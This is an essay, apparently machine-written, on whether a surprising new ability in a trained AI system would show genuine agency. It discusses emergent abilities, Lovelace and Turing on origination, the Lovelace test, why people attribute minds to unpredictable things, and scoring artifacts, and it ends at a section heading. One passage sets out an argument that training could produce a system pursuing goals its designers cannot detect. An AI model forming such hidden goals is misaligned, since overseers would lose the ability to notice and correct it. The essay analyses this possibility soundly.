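# Whether a sudden new ability in a trained AI system would show genuine agency

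## The question and the terms it needs

Suppose an image recognizer, a computer program trained only to label pictures with words such as "cat" or "bicycle", suddenly composed a piece of music. Some observers would conclude that it had developed agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals that are in some sense its own. Others would look for a measurement error, help from a person, music in the training data, or an ordinary learning mechanism that had produced an unusual result.

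The case is imaginary, but developers of real systems do sometimes find abilities they had not predicted. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes this about language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text. Each such discovery can be read in the same two ways.

### What an image recognizer is

An image recognizer is a calculation. It takes in a picture as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel, combines them with millions of other numbers, called parameters, and produces a score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is the answer.

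The parameters start out random, and nobody adjusts them by hand. A training program does that, using training data: here, a large collection of pictures that people have already labelled. For each picture the program compares the scores with the correct label and works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. Researchers call this procedure backpropagation. Each parameter then moves a small step in the better direction:

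new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error grows as that parameter grows. All these steps improve the training objective, which is loosely the share of pictures labelled correctly. In practice programmers use a smoother measure, such as the probability the network gives to the right label, because a tiny change in one parameter usually doesn't change the share of right answers at all. Programmers choose the objective, the data and the layout of the calculation, but not how the finished network tells a cat from a fox.

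Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) observe in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* that systems trained on labelled examples do not operate beyond their pre-defined labels and cannot change their own objectives as they go. The image recognizer in the thought experiment outputs a list of 1,000 scores. Those scores become music only if a decoder turns them into notes, and a person normally writes the decoder. So either somebody attached a decoder, somebody changed the network's outputs, or the system was never only an image recognizer.

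### Four kinds of jump

A sudden ability is one that is absent or at chance level in one observation and clearly present in the next, with little in between. People apply the phrase to four different comparisons:

- Between models of different size: small language models could hardly add three-digit numbers, and models past a certain size could.
- During one model's training: a network that has only memorized its practice examples begins, late and abruptly, to solve new ones, a change that researchers call grokking.
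- Between two ways of eliciting the same model, that is, of bringing out an ability it already has: adding "let's think step-by-step" to the prompt vastly improves a language model's sequential reasoning, according to work that *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) cites.
- From one domain to another: a model trained to predict the next word of internet text also writes computer programs.

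Of these, only the change during training must occur within a single network. The comparison by size is between two networks, neither of which changed suddenly. A better prompt can bring out better reasoning without changing the network's parameters. A cross-domain ability is one outside a system's stated purpose, so the system may have had it all along. The composing recognizer is a cross-domain case, and saying that its ability appeared "suddenly" adds one of the other comparisons without specifying which.

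Real cases can be just as unclear. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, when previous models had solved 2%. Because these figures compare different models, they do not show on their own how much of the gain came from training and how much from the way o3 worked through each problem.

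Very large jumps also seem to be uncommon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that general capabilities tend not to leap, citing a finding that forecasts of scores on broad tests are off by at most 20 percentage points when computing power increases tenfold. It adds that even emergent abilities do not typically jump from chance to above 90% accuracy. This evidence concerns language models, but a recognizer that went from no music to a finished piece would still be an outlier, which is a reason to check the report before explaining it.

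### Composing when asked, and composing unasked

The description "the recognizer composed music" could fit two different cases. In one, a researcher feeds pictures to the network, runs its output scores through a decoder and gets a tolerable tune. In the other, staff arrive in the morning and find that the system has written a sonata overnight. Few people would call the first case more than a surprising ability. The second seems to involve a choice, because the system made music when nobody wanted any. Nearly all of the temptation to attribute agency comes from the second case, even though the music could be identical in both.

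Wissuchek and Zschech describe a spectrum from passive systems, which act only on direct input, to autonomous agents, which operate independently. A plain recognizer is at the passive end because it computes only when it receives a picture. In the overnight scene, then, something must have run the recognizer. An investigator would want the record of what ran it, and on what input, before listening to the sonata.

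Language models are a better place to look for behaviour nobody asked for, because people can put one inside a harness (software that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions) and leave it running. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* with six commercial models, giving each three runs of ten cycles and using the closing note of each cycle as the input to the next. In seven of the 18 runs the agent built projects, in four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. One agent began with ant colonies and ended with a variant of a route-finding algorithm modelled on ant trails, plus simulation code it had no means of running.

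Nobody had requested that algorithm. But under Szeider's standing instructions, every agent could do what it wanted and "must proactively choose what to explore", and the harness restarted the agent after each cycle. So the model chose the topic, but Szeider had ordered it to do something. The choices were also fairly regular within each model. All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 produced projects, while all three of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. Szeider thinks the patterns likely reflect training data and architecture rather than self-awareness.

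Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found a similar regularity when they had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. A model talking to a copy of itself settled into its own characteristic habits, whatever the topic, and some models drew their partners into the same habits.

Other agents do rather little when given freedom. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave ten models access to the files of public-service scenarios. With no set task, the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but were idle in 80.3%, and produced a document or took up a task of their own choosing in only 18.7%. In 32.4% of the open-ended scenario runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. When agents were given an explicit task, the share of runs that produced a document rose to 86.0%. *OpenLife* (2026), which left agents running in an open online world, also found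 that genuinely self-initiated activity stayed low. However, the software it was built on included a default instruction that the agent had no independent goals, and its default when idle was silence. Idleness, like activity, may therefore reflect an agent's instructions, so judging whether a behaviour was unasked requires reading them.

### Hofstadter's bored chess program

The idea that a machine good enough at one task would turn to another is older than any of these systems. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat anyone at it. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If someone proposed a game, it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being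 able to step outside a system and survey it, and that a program with this ability would not limit itself to chess.

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch by 3½–2½ in May 1997. After the first match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the book's prediction had been thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue had no notion of poetry and could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?" It could only generate the next move. The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer* recalls some dismay among AI researchers, whose predecessors had imagined a machine that would play with human creativity and intuition.

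Davis also thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and finding the program's weaknesses. Davis may be right about that, but Hofstadter's inference still fails. Hofstadter had inferred that a certain level of performance required a certain kind of mind, and a year after Kasparov's win a program reached that level without it.

Music troubled Hofstadter more than chess did. In 1995 he came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI, a program that the music professor David Cope began developing in 1981. EMI cuts up a composer's pieces and reassembles the fragments, keeping the flow of each voice and the position of each fragment close to the originals. Hofstadter wrote in *Sounds Like Bach*, published in Outlook India, that the piece left him "truly shaken". When he played real and artificial Bach to audiences, about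 a third of listeners misjudged which was real, and at the Eastman School of Music nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook an EMI mazurka for genuine Chopin.

EMI nevertheless gives us no reason to call it an agent. Cope built it to compose, and he supplied the pieces that it recombined. If such a program can produce music good enough to fool professors, the quality of the recognizer's music is very weak evidence of agency. The remaining evidence to consider is that the recognizer moved from pictures to music, and that nobody asked it to.

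### Ability, agency, creativity and consciousness

Deep Blue had an ability because it could play chess reliably under known conditions. Having an ability does not by itself show agency, which Wissuchek and Zschech describe broadly as a capacity to act independently, make decisions and pursue objectives. Philosophers disagree about whether agency requires mental states such as desires.

According to *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026), to credit a system with creative ability is to have reason to think it could keep producing novel and valuable things. One such reason is knowing that engineers built the system for that purpose, which lets an observer be fairly confident after only a few good pieces. That reason applies to EMI but not to the recognizer, which nobody built to compose. A single good piece from the recognizer might be a fluke, so it is weaker evidence than the same piece from a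 music program.

The recognizer's case does not raise the question of consciousness, meaning whether the system experiences anything. A system might pursue goals without experiencing anything, and the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik remarks in MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) that consciousness is hard even to define. In the same article, the philosopher David Chalmers says that if he had encountered systems like ChatGPT in the 1990s, when nobody could have explained how they worked, he would have thought it fairly likely that they were conscious. But he told an AI conference that large language models lacked too many of the likely requirements for consciousness. His remark also applies to agency, because the same behaviour can support different conclusions once people know what produces it.

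### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on AI often call a surprising ability "emergent", and they use the word in two ways. The older use comes from the study of complex systems, where the word describes something, such as an ant colony or a market, whose behaviour is hard to work out from its parts. For neural networks, it covers anything the network learned that nobody designed. CSET points out that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, whether it is telling cats from foxes or composing.

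The newer use of "emergent" concerns model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones do not. CSET notes that the paper elsewhere also requires that the ability appear abruptly and that the trend in smaller models not have predicted it. In the wording quoted by *Emergence* (2025), an ability to do tasks from a few examples in the prompt is emergent if performance is random up to some scale and well above random beyond it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that such a definition describes the shape of a graph, ignores the mechanism inside the model, and gives the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that the research literature uses "emergence" for both sudden jumps and capacities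 that models were not trained for.

A reader who confuses the two meanings can easily add a third that neither contains. CSET quotes a voiceover from the television programme *60 Minutes* saying that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills", and comments that self-teaching was never part of any scientific definition. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* has a term for the stronger idea, "emergent agency", which it uses when emergent behaviour makes a system more of an agent. Showing that a given ability does this requires separate evidence.

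### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument from the recognizer's music to its agency has three premises and two conclusions.

1. People trained the system for A, labelling pictures. A search of the training data tests this premise, since data collected for one purpose may contain material for another.
2. The system now does B, composing music. A check of the measurement tests whether the ability jumped or only the score did.
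3. No feature of measurement, human help, data or learning explains B. The checks of measurement and data bear on this premise too. So do a search for people who supplied part of the ability, through a prompt, a decoder or a choice of the best outputs, and an examination of what changed inside the network.
4. So the system originated B. This step needs surprise to be evidence of origination. The Lovelace test, a proposed test of machine minds that a system passes when it reliably produces something its designers cannot account for, depends on a similar step.
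5. So the system is an agent. Tests of whether its behaviour adapts in favour of a particular outcome bear on this conclusion. A separate judgement of creativity is also necessary, because a system might originate music while pursuing nothing.

Premise 2 has the same ambiguity as the two scenes. "Does B" can mean that the system composes when someone asks or that it started composing by itself. The first is easier to establish, but the conclusion depends on the second. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

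The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the hardest to support. A single good explanation would refute it, and no number of failed searches can rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of. Saying that an ability can't be predicted is also a much weaker claim than saying that it can't be explained. CSET describes the unexpected abilities of language models as hard to foresee, but not magical or inexplicable.

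A more serious case for unexpected agency does not need premise 3. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that training a sufficiently sophisticated system on a task that does not appear to involve agency, such as predicting text, could in principle produce internal computation that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. The designers might not expect this, and might be unable to tell whether it had happened. The argument offers no evidence that it has happened in any particular system. If it did happen, the goals would come from training, so learning and agency are compatible explanations. Tracing the recognizer's music to an ordinary learning mechanism would defeat the five-step argument, but an investigator would still have to test the system for goals.

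## Whether surprise is evidence that a machine originated something

The argument that the recognizer's music shows agency assumes that the machine must be the source of the music if nobody expected it and nobody can explain it. People have disputed that assumption since 1843, when the only general-purpose computer was a design on paper.

### Lovelace's composing engine

In 1840 the mathematician Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he designed but never completed. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French. Ada Lovelace translated it into English and added long notes, which she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage and published in October 1843.

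Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, and a person had to calculate the first entries of a table before the engine could extend it. The Analytical Engine would take its instructions from punched cards, as a Jacquard loom does, so a person would need to supply only the sequence of operations and some starting numbers. In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace saw that the operations need not involve numbers. She wrote that the engine might compose music of any length or complexity if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could handle.

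Lovelace's famous objection comes later in the same notes, in Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full. She warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do.

Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine might compose music, but she denied that it would originate anything. Her objection depends on who supplied the operations. If the engine composed music, whoever worked out the rules of harmony and punched the cards would have supplied them, however beautiful or unexpected the result.

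Lovelace's objection does not easily apply to a trained network. Programmers write the training procedure, but not the operations that distinguish a cat from a fox. To apply the objection to the image recognizer, one has to argue that ordering a machine to train amounts to ordering whatever the training produces. That view is defensible, but it is a stronger claim than Lovelace's, because a person had to understand each operation before the engine she described could perform it.

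### Turing's reply

A century later, Turing (1950) answered Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, as one of nine objections to thinking machines. He thought she had described the evidence available to her but had not shown that a machine could never originate anything. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage, enough speed and the right program, it could imitate any machine that works in separate steps. If any such machine could originate something, then in a sense the engine could too.

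He then considered two rewordings. The first was that machines never do anything really new, and he replied by asking who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by a teacher. He preferred the second, that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could contradict it from experience, writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was largely because he calculated in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage was the same at two points, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result.

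Turing expected his critic to attribute such surprises to a creative mental act by Turing himself and give the machine no credit. He answered that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book. If the observer's contribution meant that the machine deserved no credit, human authors would deserve none either.

Turing's reply works against that critic, but it treats surprise as something that happens in the observer, whether the source is a machine or a person, so surprise cannot tell us which sources originate things. His own example is hardly a case of origination, since the voltage was what the circuit required and he had miscalculated it. Lovelace's objection was also not about surprise. A hailstorm in June surprises people without originating anything, and a prolific composer's fortieth quartet may be original work even if it surprises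 nobody.

Two other passages in Turing's paper show how much surprise depends on what the observer knows. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, though he himself knew the rule he had programmed. He also described computers with a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die and store the result. Some people said that such a machine had free will, a phrase he would not use himself. He pointed out that an observer cannot normally tell a random machine from one whose choices depend on the digits of pi.

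Turing's better reply to Lovelace comes at the end of the paper, where he proposes building a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He predicted that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. This describes the people who train image recognizers fairly well. Given the teacher's ignorance, Turing found it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

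However, a teacher's ignorance does not make the pupil original. Turing also offered an analogy for what more might be needed. An idea put into a machine may die away like the sound of a piano string after the hammer strikes it, or it may act like a neutron entering an atomic pile above a critical size, where one disturbance sets off more and more. He thought most human minds were below the critical size, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea presented to them, while a few produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" and admitted that the comparison proved nothing. It does at least direct attention to the machine, because it compares what comes out with what somebody put in. In a BBC broadcast the following year, he returned to what observers expect, saying that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had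 anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

### The Lovelace test

In Turing's best-known proposal, the imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, objected in 2001 that this rewards programmers who are good at fooling people. They proposed a test of whether the designer can account for what the machine did. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets it out as three conditions. A system passes if and only if:

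1. it produces some output;
2. the output results from a process that the system can repeat, and is not a fluke hardware error;
3. its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced the output.

The third condition replaces Turing's "did not expect" with "cannot explain", which is much harder to satisfy. Turing did not expect his voltages, but he could explain them once he had checked his work. The engineer Robert Marks, who defends the test, makes the same distinction. He writes in *Machines with Minds?* that programs' answers sometimes surprise him too, but that they always result from the programming.

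Bringsjord and colleagues thought Turing's reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. They argued that computers do unintended things because people are not clever or careful enough, or because hardware occasionally fails. *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015) quotes their example of a robot on a car assembly line that attaches the spare tyre to the bumper by mistake. Some designers see this as the first step towards a new kind of vehicle, but Bringsjord and colleagues say nobody would credit the robot with originating it.

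If a hardware fluke misplaced the tyre, the second condition rules the robot out. But the cause might instead be a programmer's bug, which can repeat every time the program runs. In that case only the third condition excludes the robot, because a programmer who looks for the bug can find it. *The Lovelace Test Responds* asks who should get the credit for the new car if the robot doesn't. Possibly nobody should, because the designers recognized the value of an accident, and accidents can be new and useful without anyone having originated them.

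The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Turing by using a weaker sense of "originate". It argues that, in the relevant sense, people originate something nearly every time they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. It left open whether computers could do the same. Language models now do so routinely, so they originate things by this standard. But origination in this sense is too ordinary to support a conclusion about agency. Someone who wants to infer goals from the recognizer's music needs a stronger sense of the word and has to show that the music meets it.

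### What "cannot explain" means for a neural network

Under a loose reading of the third condition, a system passes if its designers cannot usefully explain why it produced one output rather than another. Most outputs of most large networks meet that condition. The people who built an image recognizer, for example, usually can't explain why it gave one photograph of a cat a score of 0.93 and a similar one 0.88. The same photograph gets the same score each time, so the recognizer also meets the second condition. It therefore passes the test by labelling cats, without composing anything.

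On a strict reading, the test is whether the designers could explain the output in principle. They have the picture, every parameter and the rules for combining them, so they could work through the whole calculation by hand. If labelling one picture took four billion multiplications, a person doing one a second would finish in about 127 years. The explanation would be tedious but complete. Riedl reports a similar criticism, that no system can pass the test because anyone able to build it could explain its output, given enough time. On this criticism, even learning systems fail, because a person could deduce what data would have led to the output.

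The strict reading also excludes much more than computers. If a composer's brain follows physical laws, somebody with complete knowledge of it and unlimited time could account for her sonata. Genuine randomness in the brain would leave gaps in the account, but a thrown die leaves gaps too without originating anything. Since no physical thing can pass this test, it can't distinguish the physical things that originate their work from those that don't.

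A reasonable position between these two would require an explanation short enough to understand, for instance one that identifies which features of the input mattered and what each part of the network contributed. Researchers have produced such explanations for some small networks. On this reading, though, a system that passes the test could later fail it because somebody published an analysis, even though the system itself had not changed. A laboratory could even bring its system closer to passing by losing the records of how it was trained. The wording "anyone with the designer's knowledge" allows for a careless designer, but the result still depends on what people knew at the time.

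Bringsjord and colleagues described the test as a relation between a system, its output and its human architect. It is a mistake for a reader to treat a fact about that relation as a fact about the machine. The recognizer's builders cannot explain its music, but that is partly a fact about the builders. It gives them a reason to investigate, but by itself it is very little evidence of what they will find.

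### How the test's defenders answer

In an interview with Marks, published as Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord imagined AI researchers objecting that their neural networks must meet his condition, since he himself had criticized them as black boxes. He thought this reply "to some degree, dishonest". People may not know how a network learned to keep a car in its lane, he argued, but they understand the task perfectly well, and it is simple.

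Bringsjord treated AlphaGo the same way. In its 2016 match with the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program made a move that went against all convention and that many people called creative. Bringsjord pointed out that perfect play in Go is easy to define. A fast enough machine could search the possible continuations with a simple algorithm and would repeatedly make baffling, effective moves. A novel is different, he said, because nobody has an algorithm for writing sentences like Flannery O'Connor's. A novel of the right sort would get his attention, once he had verified that nobody had stored any of it in the machine beforehand.

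This answer handles the lane-keeping case, but it adds a condition missing from the three clauses, that people must have no algorithm for the task. The answer now depends mostly on that condition, which itself depends on what people know. The condition also does little to help the recognizer's case. Cope could describe how EMI composed its mazurkas, so people do have an algorithm for at least some music. A recognizer that produced similar pieces by a mysterious method would be in the same position as AlphaGo.

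The interview also covers a case similar to the recognizer's. Marks suggested that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play checkers without additional programming. Bringsjord agreed that this would be creative in a problem-solving way, but said the jump is small because Go and checkers have the same formal structure. He ranked higher a case in which a machine takes something people built for one domain and does something completely different with it. He named this kind of creativity after MacGyver, the television character who improvises with whatever is available. He did not know of any examples, and he still considered it far short of "genuine origination". So Bringsjord, the test's best-known defender, would probably not accept the recognizer's move from pictures to music as a pass, even if the reports were true.

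Bringsjord told Vice that if intelligence includes free will of the most self-determining sort, it is extremely hard to see how machines could ever achieve it. For him, the point of the test is that machines may never pass it. But this makes failure hard to interpret, because if no machine could pass, a recognizer's failure would show only that it is a machine.

### Lovelace 2.0

Riedl's revision drops the question of what the designer can explain. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and sets any number of constraints on it in ordinary language. The system must produce something that the evaluator accepts as an example of that type and as meeting every constraint. A referee can veto constraints that would be unrealistic for an average person. Riedl gives the example of asking for a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl rescues the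 world with the help of a talking cat.

To compare systems, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another in each round until the system fails. The score is the average number of rounds that the system passes. If three evaluators see their first failures in rounds 4, 6 and 8, the system has passed 3, 5 and 7 rounds, an average of 5. (Riedl's formula averages the round numbers of the failures, which would give 6, but the ranking of systems comes out the same.)

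Evaluators can run this test, and its constraints make it hard to pass by copying an existing work. But Riedl sets no score at which a system counts as intelligent, and he requires no more aesthetic quality than an unskilled person could manage. His test also doesn't address Lovelace's question, because a system may pass even if its designers understand it completely. When he wrote, he judged that no existing story generator could pass, mostly because people had to describe the story's world to such programs in advance. A current language model can write about the girl and the talking cat in seconds, which is evidence of its ability but doesn't settle whether it has any goals.

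Surprise has a more useful role in Lovelace 2.0. A sceptical evaluator picks constraints that she expects the system to fail, so a success contradicts a prediction she made in advance. Turing's hurried assumptions about voltages were not deliberate predictions of this kind. An evaluator might ask the recognizer for a waltz, then for a waltz in a minor key that ends with its opening phrase. But the recognizer accepts only pictures, so it cannot receive the request, and any tune from its decoder would meet the constraints only by luck. Even a success would involve music made on request, so the test does not apply to the overnight scene, in which nobody requested anything.

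### How much a surprise should change an observer's mind

Some surprises are just failed predictions, such as Turing's wrong guesses about voltages, and people correct the mistake and carry on. Others make people revise how they understand a subject. AlphaGo's move was the more serious kind, because it led expert players to reconsider strategies they had long shared. Even so, it was one legal move among a vast number, and it took experts to see why it mattered.

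Surprise bears on whether a machine originated something only if the machine was trying to make something new. A songwriter who breaks with the conventions of her genre knows what her listeners expect and works against it, whereas a rainbow can astonish people with no effort behind it. The strength of the surprise doesn't show whether there was such an effort. That requires other evidence, such as signs that the system represented what its audience would expect and changed its output accordingly.

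Surprise can still count for something, and simple arithmetic shows how much. The odds that a machine originated an output, after a surprise, are:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the surprise if the machine originated the output ÷ chance of the surprise if an ordinary mechanism produced it)

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that a machine originated an output are 1 to 1,000 before anyone sees it, that an originated output would always surprise people, and that an ordinary output surprises them 5% of the time. Surprise then multiplies the odds by 20, raising them to 1 to 50, or about a 2% chance. In this example, surprise is real evidence of origination, but not nearly enough to establish agency.

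Even this overstates the evidence if somebody selected the output. Suppose the staff looked through 100 independent ordinary outputs, each with a 5% chance of surprising them, and reported the strangest. The chance that at least one would surprise them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, so their report barely changes the odds that the machine originated something. Judging the recognizer's sonata therefore requires knowing how many other outputs people heard first.

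### Why unpredictable things seem to have minds

Arithmetic like this conflicts with a strong habit of attributing minds to things, including animals, gadgets and gods. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) proposed that people do this partly because of "effectance motivation", the basic wish to understand, predict and control their surroundings. People know a great deal about human motives, and can use that knowledge when they have no better way to predict what something will do.

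Some earlier evidence pointed the same way but was weak. In one experiment, people rated a relatively unpredictable dog as having more humanlike traits, such as a conscious will, than a predictable one. Participants with a strong desire for control gave both dogs higher ratings. However, a separate group had judged which dog was less predictable, and the dogs might have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. In another experiment, people who had no control over moving marbles used more intentional language to describe them than people who had control. But the experimenters counted only the words people used, and participants without control may have had more to say.

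Waytz and colleagues ran six studies to test the causal claim more directly. In the first four, beginning with one on computers, greater unpredictability led people to attribute more humanlike mental qualities to things. In the fifth, a greater incentive to predict accurately what something would do next had the same effect. Brain imaging showed activity similar to that seen when people think about other people's minds. The sixth study tested the reverse effect and found that treating something as humanlike made it seem more predictable and understandable.

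These results show that the less predictable a thing is, the more it seems to have a mind, whether or not it has one. An unpredictable thing may still have a mind, so the results do not show that any particular attribution is false. But a recognizer that composes overnight is highly unpredictable, so its staff would tend to feel that it had a mind even if the cause were a scheduling error. That feeling should add very little to their other evidence.

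The impression may also extend beyond agency. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) note that in earlier research, people who attributed more agency to something generally also attributed more experience, or capacity to feel, to it. They proposed that the wish to predict and control draws attention to agency, while the wish for company draws attention to feelings. But if attributions of agency and experience usually rise together, an observer who senses that the recognizer "wanted" to compose may also sense that it enjoyed composing, without further evidence.

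The sixth study suggests a practical danger in explaining the result by saying "It wanted to make music." This makes the recognizer feel more understandable, so an observer who accepts it may stop looking for another cause. But Waytz and colleagues add that people trying to make sense of something may use a more suitable concept, if one is available, instead of imagining a mind. An engineer who knows how decoders, training data and scoring errors can produce strange results has several such concepts and can test each of them.

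## Check whether the ability jumped or only the score

A scoring error is the easiest of these explanations to test. A score can jump while the ability behind it grows steadily, in which case there is no sudden change to explain. An investigator can check for this by measuring the ability again with partial credit, using enough test questions to catch rare successes, and testing as many intermediate versions of the system as possible.

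### How a steady gain turns into a leap

Suppose a correct answer has ten symbols, and the scorer accepts an answer only if all ten are right. If the system gets each symbol right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right (p) | Average number right out of ten | Share of answers completely right (p¹⁰) |
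|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

As p rises from 50% to 80%, the system gets three more symbols right in a typical answer, but its all-or-nothing score reaches only 11%. Getting fewer than two more symbols right then raises that score to 90%. Someone who saw only the last column would think the system had learned nearly everything at the end.

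A short test exaggerates the effect. At p = 50%, the system answers one question in 1,024 correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it has about a 91% chance of scoring zero. A tester would need a little over 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

Progress can also look sudden when the systems tested are far apart in size. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) repeat a well-known example in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots of those scores give the accuracy per digit, which is about 22%, 43% and 93%. The step from 6 to 13 billion is roughly one doubling in size, while the step from 13 to 175 billion is almost four. Per doubling,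 the whole-answer score rose by about 6 points in the first step and 19 in the second, while the accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points and then 13. This reconstruction is rough, because a model's errors on neighbouring digits are related, but it shows that those three scores are weak evidence of a jump in ability.

### From "emergent abilities" to a "mirage"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known collection of apparent leaps, drawn from models across a wide range of sizes. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero through several tenfold increases in training computation. Scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example.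 GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection about scoring, warning that requiring an exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They also measured loss, which falls as a model gives the correct text a higher probability. On all six tasks they examined, loss was already falling in small models whose ordinary scores were still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the leaps, because leaps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

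In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the objection into a general argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They began with the finding that loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters,

loss per symbol = (N ÷ c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

chance of a correct symbol = e^(−loss)

chance that all L symbols are correct ≈ (e^(−loss))^L

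Suppose the loss is 0.7 for a model with a billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Over three such increases, the average number of wrong symbols in a ten-symbol answer falls from 5.0 to 3.0, 1.6 and 0.8. The share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 17% and 42%, even though the model doesn't change suddenly at any size.

Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because a model gets full marks for a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability and no marks otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 30% to 49% makes no difference to the score, but at 51% the model gets full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden score grows steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the result jumps from 0 to 1 if the tester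 reports only whether the score has passed a cutoff.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, counting how many symbols someone would have to edit to correct each answer. Scores then improved gradually as the models got larger, instead of leaping. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure.

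Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the leaps that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and the leaps were missing under most of the other measures, so the high share doesn't simply reflect how often those two are used. LaMDA's leaps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

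A researcher who searches enough test results for sudden leaps will probably also find a few that are due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about ten model families, which multiply to roughly 88,000 combinations, although their paper gives about a million.

Their last experiment is the closest to the composing recognizer, because it used image networks. They chose vision because they knew of no abrupt changes in ability there, and they tried to create some through their choice of measure. One family of networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that recognized handwritten characters and digits showed similar leaps when the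 researchers gave credit only for labelling every image in a set correctly.

This shows that a scoring rule can create a leap, but not that every reported leap came from one. Schaeffer and colleagues said only that some of the claimed abilities appeared to be mirages.

### Leaps that survive a smoother measure

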